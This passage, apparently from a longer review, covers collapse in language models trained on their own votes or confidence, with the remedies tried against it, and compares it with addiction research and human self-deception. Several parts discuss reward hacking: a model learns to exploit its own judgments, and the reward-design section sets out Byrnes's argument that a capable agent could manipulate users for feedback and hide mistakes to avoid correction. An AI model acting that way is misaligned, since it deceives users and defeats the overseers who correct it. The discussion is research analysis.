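Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this as a race. Imagine that a model has a separate preference for each problem, plus a shared bias that tilts all its answers the same way, such as a liking for "1". With N problems, each separate preference receives 1/N of the training signal, while the shared bias collects signal from every problem. In the simplest version, with two possible answers and three attempts per problem, the shared bias feeds on itself as long as the model gives its preferred answer less than 79% of the time. Adding problems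 slows down each separate preference, which gives the bias longer to grow. Collapse happens above a critical number of problems, approximately

ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here δ is the size of the random tilt that starts the process, λ is how strongly the shared bias affects each answer, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Halving λ raises the threshold roughly fourfold.

In a small network, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism. However, the theory's predictions for that network were right no more often than those of a rule that always predicts collapse.

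For a related reason, training on majority votes can work even when many of the votes are wrong. Each update adds up the changes from a batch of problems, so unrelated errors partly cancel. If 100 wrong labels each push the weights by one unit in unrelated directions, their combined push is only about √100 = 10 units, compared with 100 if they all push in the same direction. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that majority votes and true answers gave updates in the same expected direction, within measurement error, on five models. Randomly reversing 30% of the true rewards left that direction intact, but reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length ruined it.

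Wrong labels seem to do the most harm when they share a pattern, and a model that drifts towards "1" everywhere makes errors of this kind. One of Wilson and colleagues' comparisons covers only the first 20 training steps, which may be too early to see such a drift. Even in their experiments, the model trained on true answers performed better in the end.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) supports the idea that wrong labels cause the later decline. The model's own labels became less accurate before its performance fell. Hiding the wrong labels kept training stable, but this requires knowing the true answers.

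### Attempts to prevent the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before performance collapses. Shafayat and colleagues could find the peak in performance by checking the model's answers to just 1% of the problems against the true answers. They also found that taking all the labels from the original model before training began made training more stable and worked about as well as using labels that changed with the model. Using only the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse for three passes through the data. However, the model's reward soon reached about 0.9 out of 1, which left it little to learn from, and the researchers accept that longer training might still make it collapse.

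Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of making the labels harder to manipulate. In the first, the majority answer to a reworded question provides the label for the original, and vice versa. In the second, the labels come from a "teacher", a copy of the model that changes slowly as the model learns. These are the results for a 4-billion-weight model trained on about 14,000 DAPO problems:

| Source of the reward | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition problems (AIME 2024) |
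|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.2% | 4.6% |
| Own confidence | 44.8% | 8.9% |
| Own majority vote | 64.1% | 9.2% |
| Votes on reworded questions | 75.9% | 10.6% |
| Slowly changing teacher | 91.9% | 14.3% |
| True answers | 85.1% | 20.6% |

The teacher did better than the true answers on the easier test but clearly worse on the harder one. Rewording the questions prevented collapse on an easier data set but not on this one.

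Lu and colleagues kept confidence as the signal but used it more selectively. Their method rewards an answer only if it ranks above at least three quarters of the other eligible answers in a comparison of the words the model was most confident about, those it was least confident about and several levels in between. The average score of a small mathematics model across 12 benchmarks rose from 24.0 to 39.2, compared with 36.1 for training on true answers. A Llama model's score rose only from 24.7 to 26.2, a smaller gain than with ordinary majority voting.

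*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) calculates that another idea, a bonus for rare answers, can work if the bonus is large enough. It has to be two to three times larger if the program adds it after rescaling the rewards rather than before. But a model can vary its answers without getting them right. When Ding rewarded variety across a batch of problems, the network stopped giving one uniform answer, but its accuracy still suffered because the collapse moved to a different shared direction.

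He and colleagues expect more from outside checks, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof, because these don't become less reliable as the model changes. They tested a related method on puzzles where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The model judged its own solutions, which is easier than finding them. Its judgments became less accurate around step 200 as it learned to exploit them, then recovered, and its solutions kept improving. Because the model was still its own judge, the experiment shows that easy checking helps, but not that an outside judge is necessary.

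### When a drug captures the goal

People can't edit their reward functions, but they can take drugs that act directly on the brain's reward system. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist A. David Redish modelled this with a change to the reward prediction error. In his model, the drug produces a surge of dopamine, D, that no expectation can cancel:

error = the larger of (usual error + D) and D

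If D is 0.2 and the learner corrects its estimate by the full error, every dose raises the drug's estimated value by at least 0.2, so the estimate grows without limit. A practical version of Gershman's agent might choose goals by their past errors, and such a learner would never find this goal "played out".

One of the model's predictions turned out to be wrong. Once an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone added to the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. If cocaine always caused a surprise, as the model assumes, animals should still learn about the tone when the reward is cocaine. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in rats in 2007 and found that the first signal did block learning about the second. Rats therefore seem to learn to expect cocaine's effects, at least in part.

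The older view is that drug use becomes a compulsive habit. In Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins's influential 2005 version, people first take a drug because they want its effects, then out of habit, and finally under compulsion. A habit is a response to a situation that continues even when the person no longer wants the result. In a 2002 experiment by Dickinson, Wood and Smith, rats pressed one lever for alcohol and another for food. The researchers then made either the alcohol or the food unpleasant. Rats that had come to dislike the food pressed less for it, but those that had come to dislike the alcohol kept pressing for it.

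The rival view is that addicted people pursue a goal skilfully, but the drug has given that goal far too much value. Someone whose dealer has disappeared may need to borrow money, invent an excuse and find a new supplier, which no fixed habit could do. Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2018) tested this idea by making rats solve a new puzzle every day to get cocaine, so that they couldn't rely on habit. The rats still developed signs of addiction, including taking more of the drug and continuing despite unpleasant consequences.

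People with addictions also respond to other incentives. In a 1994 trial of 40 people in treatment for cocaine dependence, Stephen Higgins and colleagues gave half of them vouchers for drug-free urine samples. In that group, 75% completed 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40% of the others. In a 2020 review of animal and human studies, Lee Hogarth concluded that the evidence that addiction reflects excessive goal-directed choice, especially in a bad mood, is stronger than the evidence that it reflects habit or compulsion.

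Both views could be partly right, since a person might plan carefully to get cigarettes and then light one without thinking. The puzzle experiment ruled out habit only for obtaining the drug. But habit alone is a poor explanation for how people get drugs when circumstances change. An addicted person may plan as well as ever, unlike a collapsing language model, which eventually writes nonsense.

Gershman also mentions the possibility that people take more of a drug to compensate when its pleasure fades. This doesn't follow easily from his rule. If a person still expects the old pleasure, each dose is a disappointment, and an agent that seeks pleasant surprises should choose something else.

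### What keeps most people from fooling themselves?

A runner could decide that sitting on the sofa counts as finishing a marathon. Few people do this, partly because their bodies keep responding to unmet needs. Telling yourself that you have eaten doesn't stop hunger for long. But an animal can neglect its needs if it has direct access to reward. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food or another for electrical stimulation of the brain. Some rats chose stimulation so often that they starved.

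Other people also help, because a runner can't easily persuade a timekeeper that 4:02 was really 3:58. They help most when they don't share her illusions. Friends who share a false belief will only make each other more confident, just as majority votes fail when a model's errors are correlated.

The third safeguard is that learners often encounter evidence against their false beliefs. *The Slow Decay and Quick Revival of Self-Deception* (Zoë Chance and colleagues, 2015) studied this. People who had the answers while taking a test did well, and then expected to do well on a second test without them. Their expectations became realistic only after several tests of their true ability. When they got another chance to cheat, they overrated themselves again. So experience can correct one false belief without making a person less likely to form another.

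These safeguards work best for goals with an outside test. Someone who wants to be kind can redefine kindness to fit whatever she does, and it may take years for anyone to contradict her. People may also differ in how easily they fool themselves. Gershman suggests this could depend on α, the weight his theory gives to value as opposed to pleasant surprise.

### Should designers write the reward, or should it change?

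Byrnes, who divides the brain into learning and steering subsystems, thinks designing reward functions for brain-like AI should be its own research field. His main argument is that a tiny piece of code can determine what a powerful learner does. A program like AlphaZero becomes very good at winning a board game if it gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and equally good at losing if we swap the two numbers. Yet he estimates that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook has only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be.

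He also thinks the problem is hard. In practice, the good-sounding rule "punish the AI for lying" is the same as the bad-sounding rule "punish the AI for getting caught lying", because only detected lies can trigger the punishment. He proposes studying how inborn human rewards at least sometimes lead to compassion and respect for norms, and using the answer as a starting point for machines. He doesn't claim to know a reward function that would work, and says learning that none exists would be useful.

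David Silver and Richard Sutton are more optimistic about rewards that change. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) describes a user asking an agent to improve his fitness. A neural network turns this request into a reward based on measurements like heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjusts the reward according to the user's feedback. Their best argument is that designers will make mistakes, and a reward that can change gives people a chance to correct those mistakes before they do much harm. The success of learned losses such as DiscoRL's also suggests that search can find better training signals than experts can write by hand.

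Byrnes replies that the user's feedback then becomes the real objective, and a capable agent could get good feedback by manipulating the user. It might also hide its mistakes if being corrected would reduce its reward. Defenders of changeable rewards can answer that a fixed reward has the same problem without the chance of correction, since a powerful learner will find the flaws in any formula people write. Byrnes could accept this and still say that designing the rule for changing the reward is itself a reward design problem.

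The self-reward experiments support part of each argument. They show that a learner's own agreement or confidence is a dangerous standard when nothing else constrains it, as Byrnes would expect. But labels that never change aren't always best. When Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model on DAPO, it scored 54.4% on one set of competition problems when a slowly changing teacher supplied the labels, 51.7% when the teacher never changed, and 50.0% when the labels came from the model's own latest votes. The voting rule stayed the same throughout, so the result supports updating the labels slowly but doesn't show what would happen if the model could rewrite the rule.
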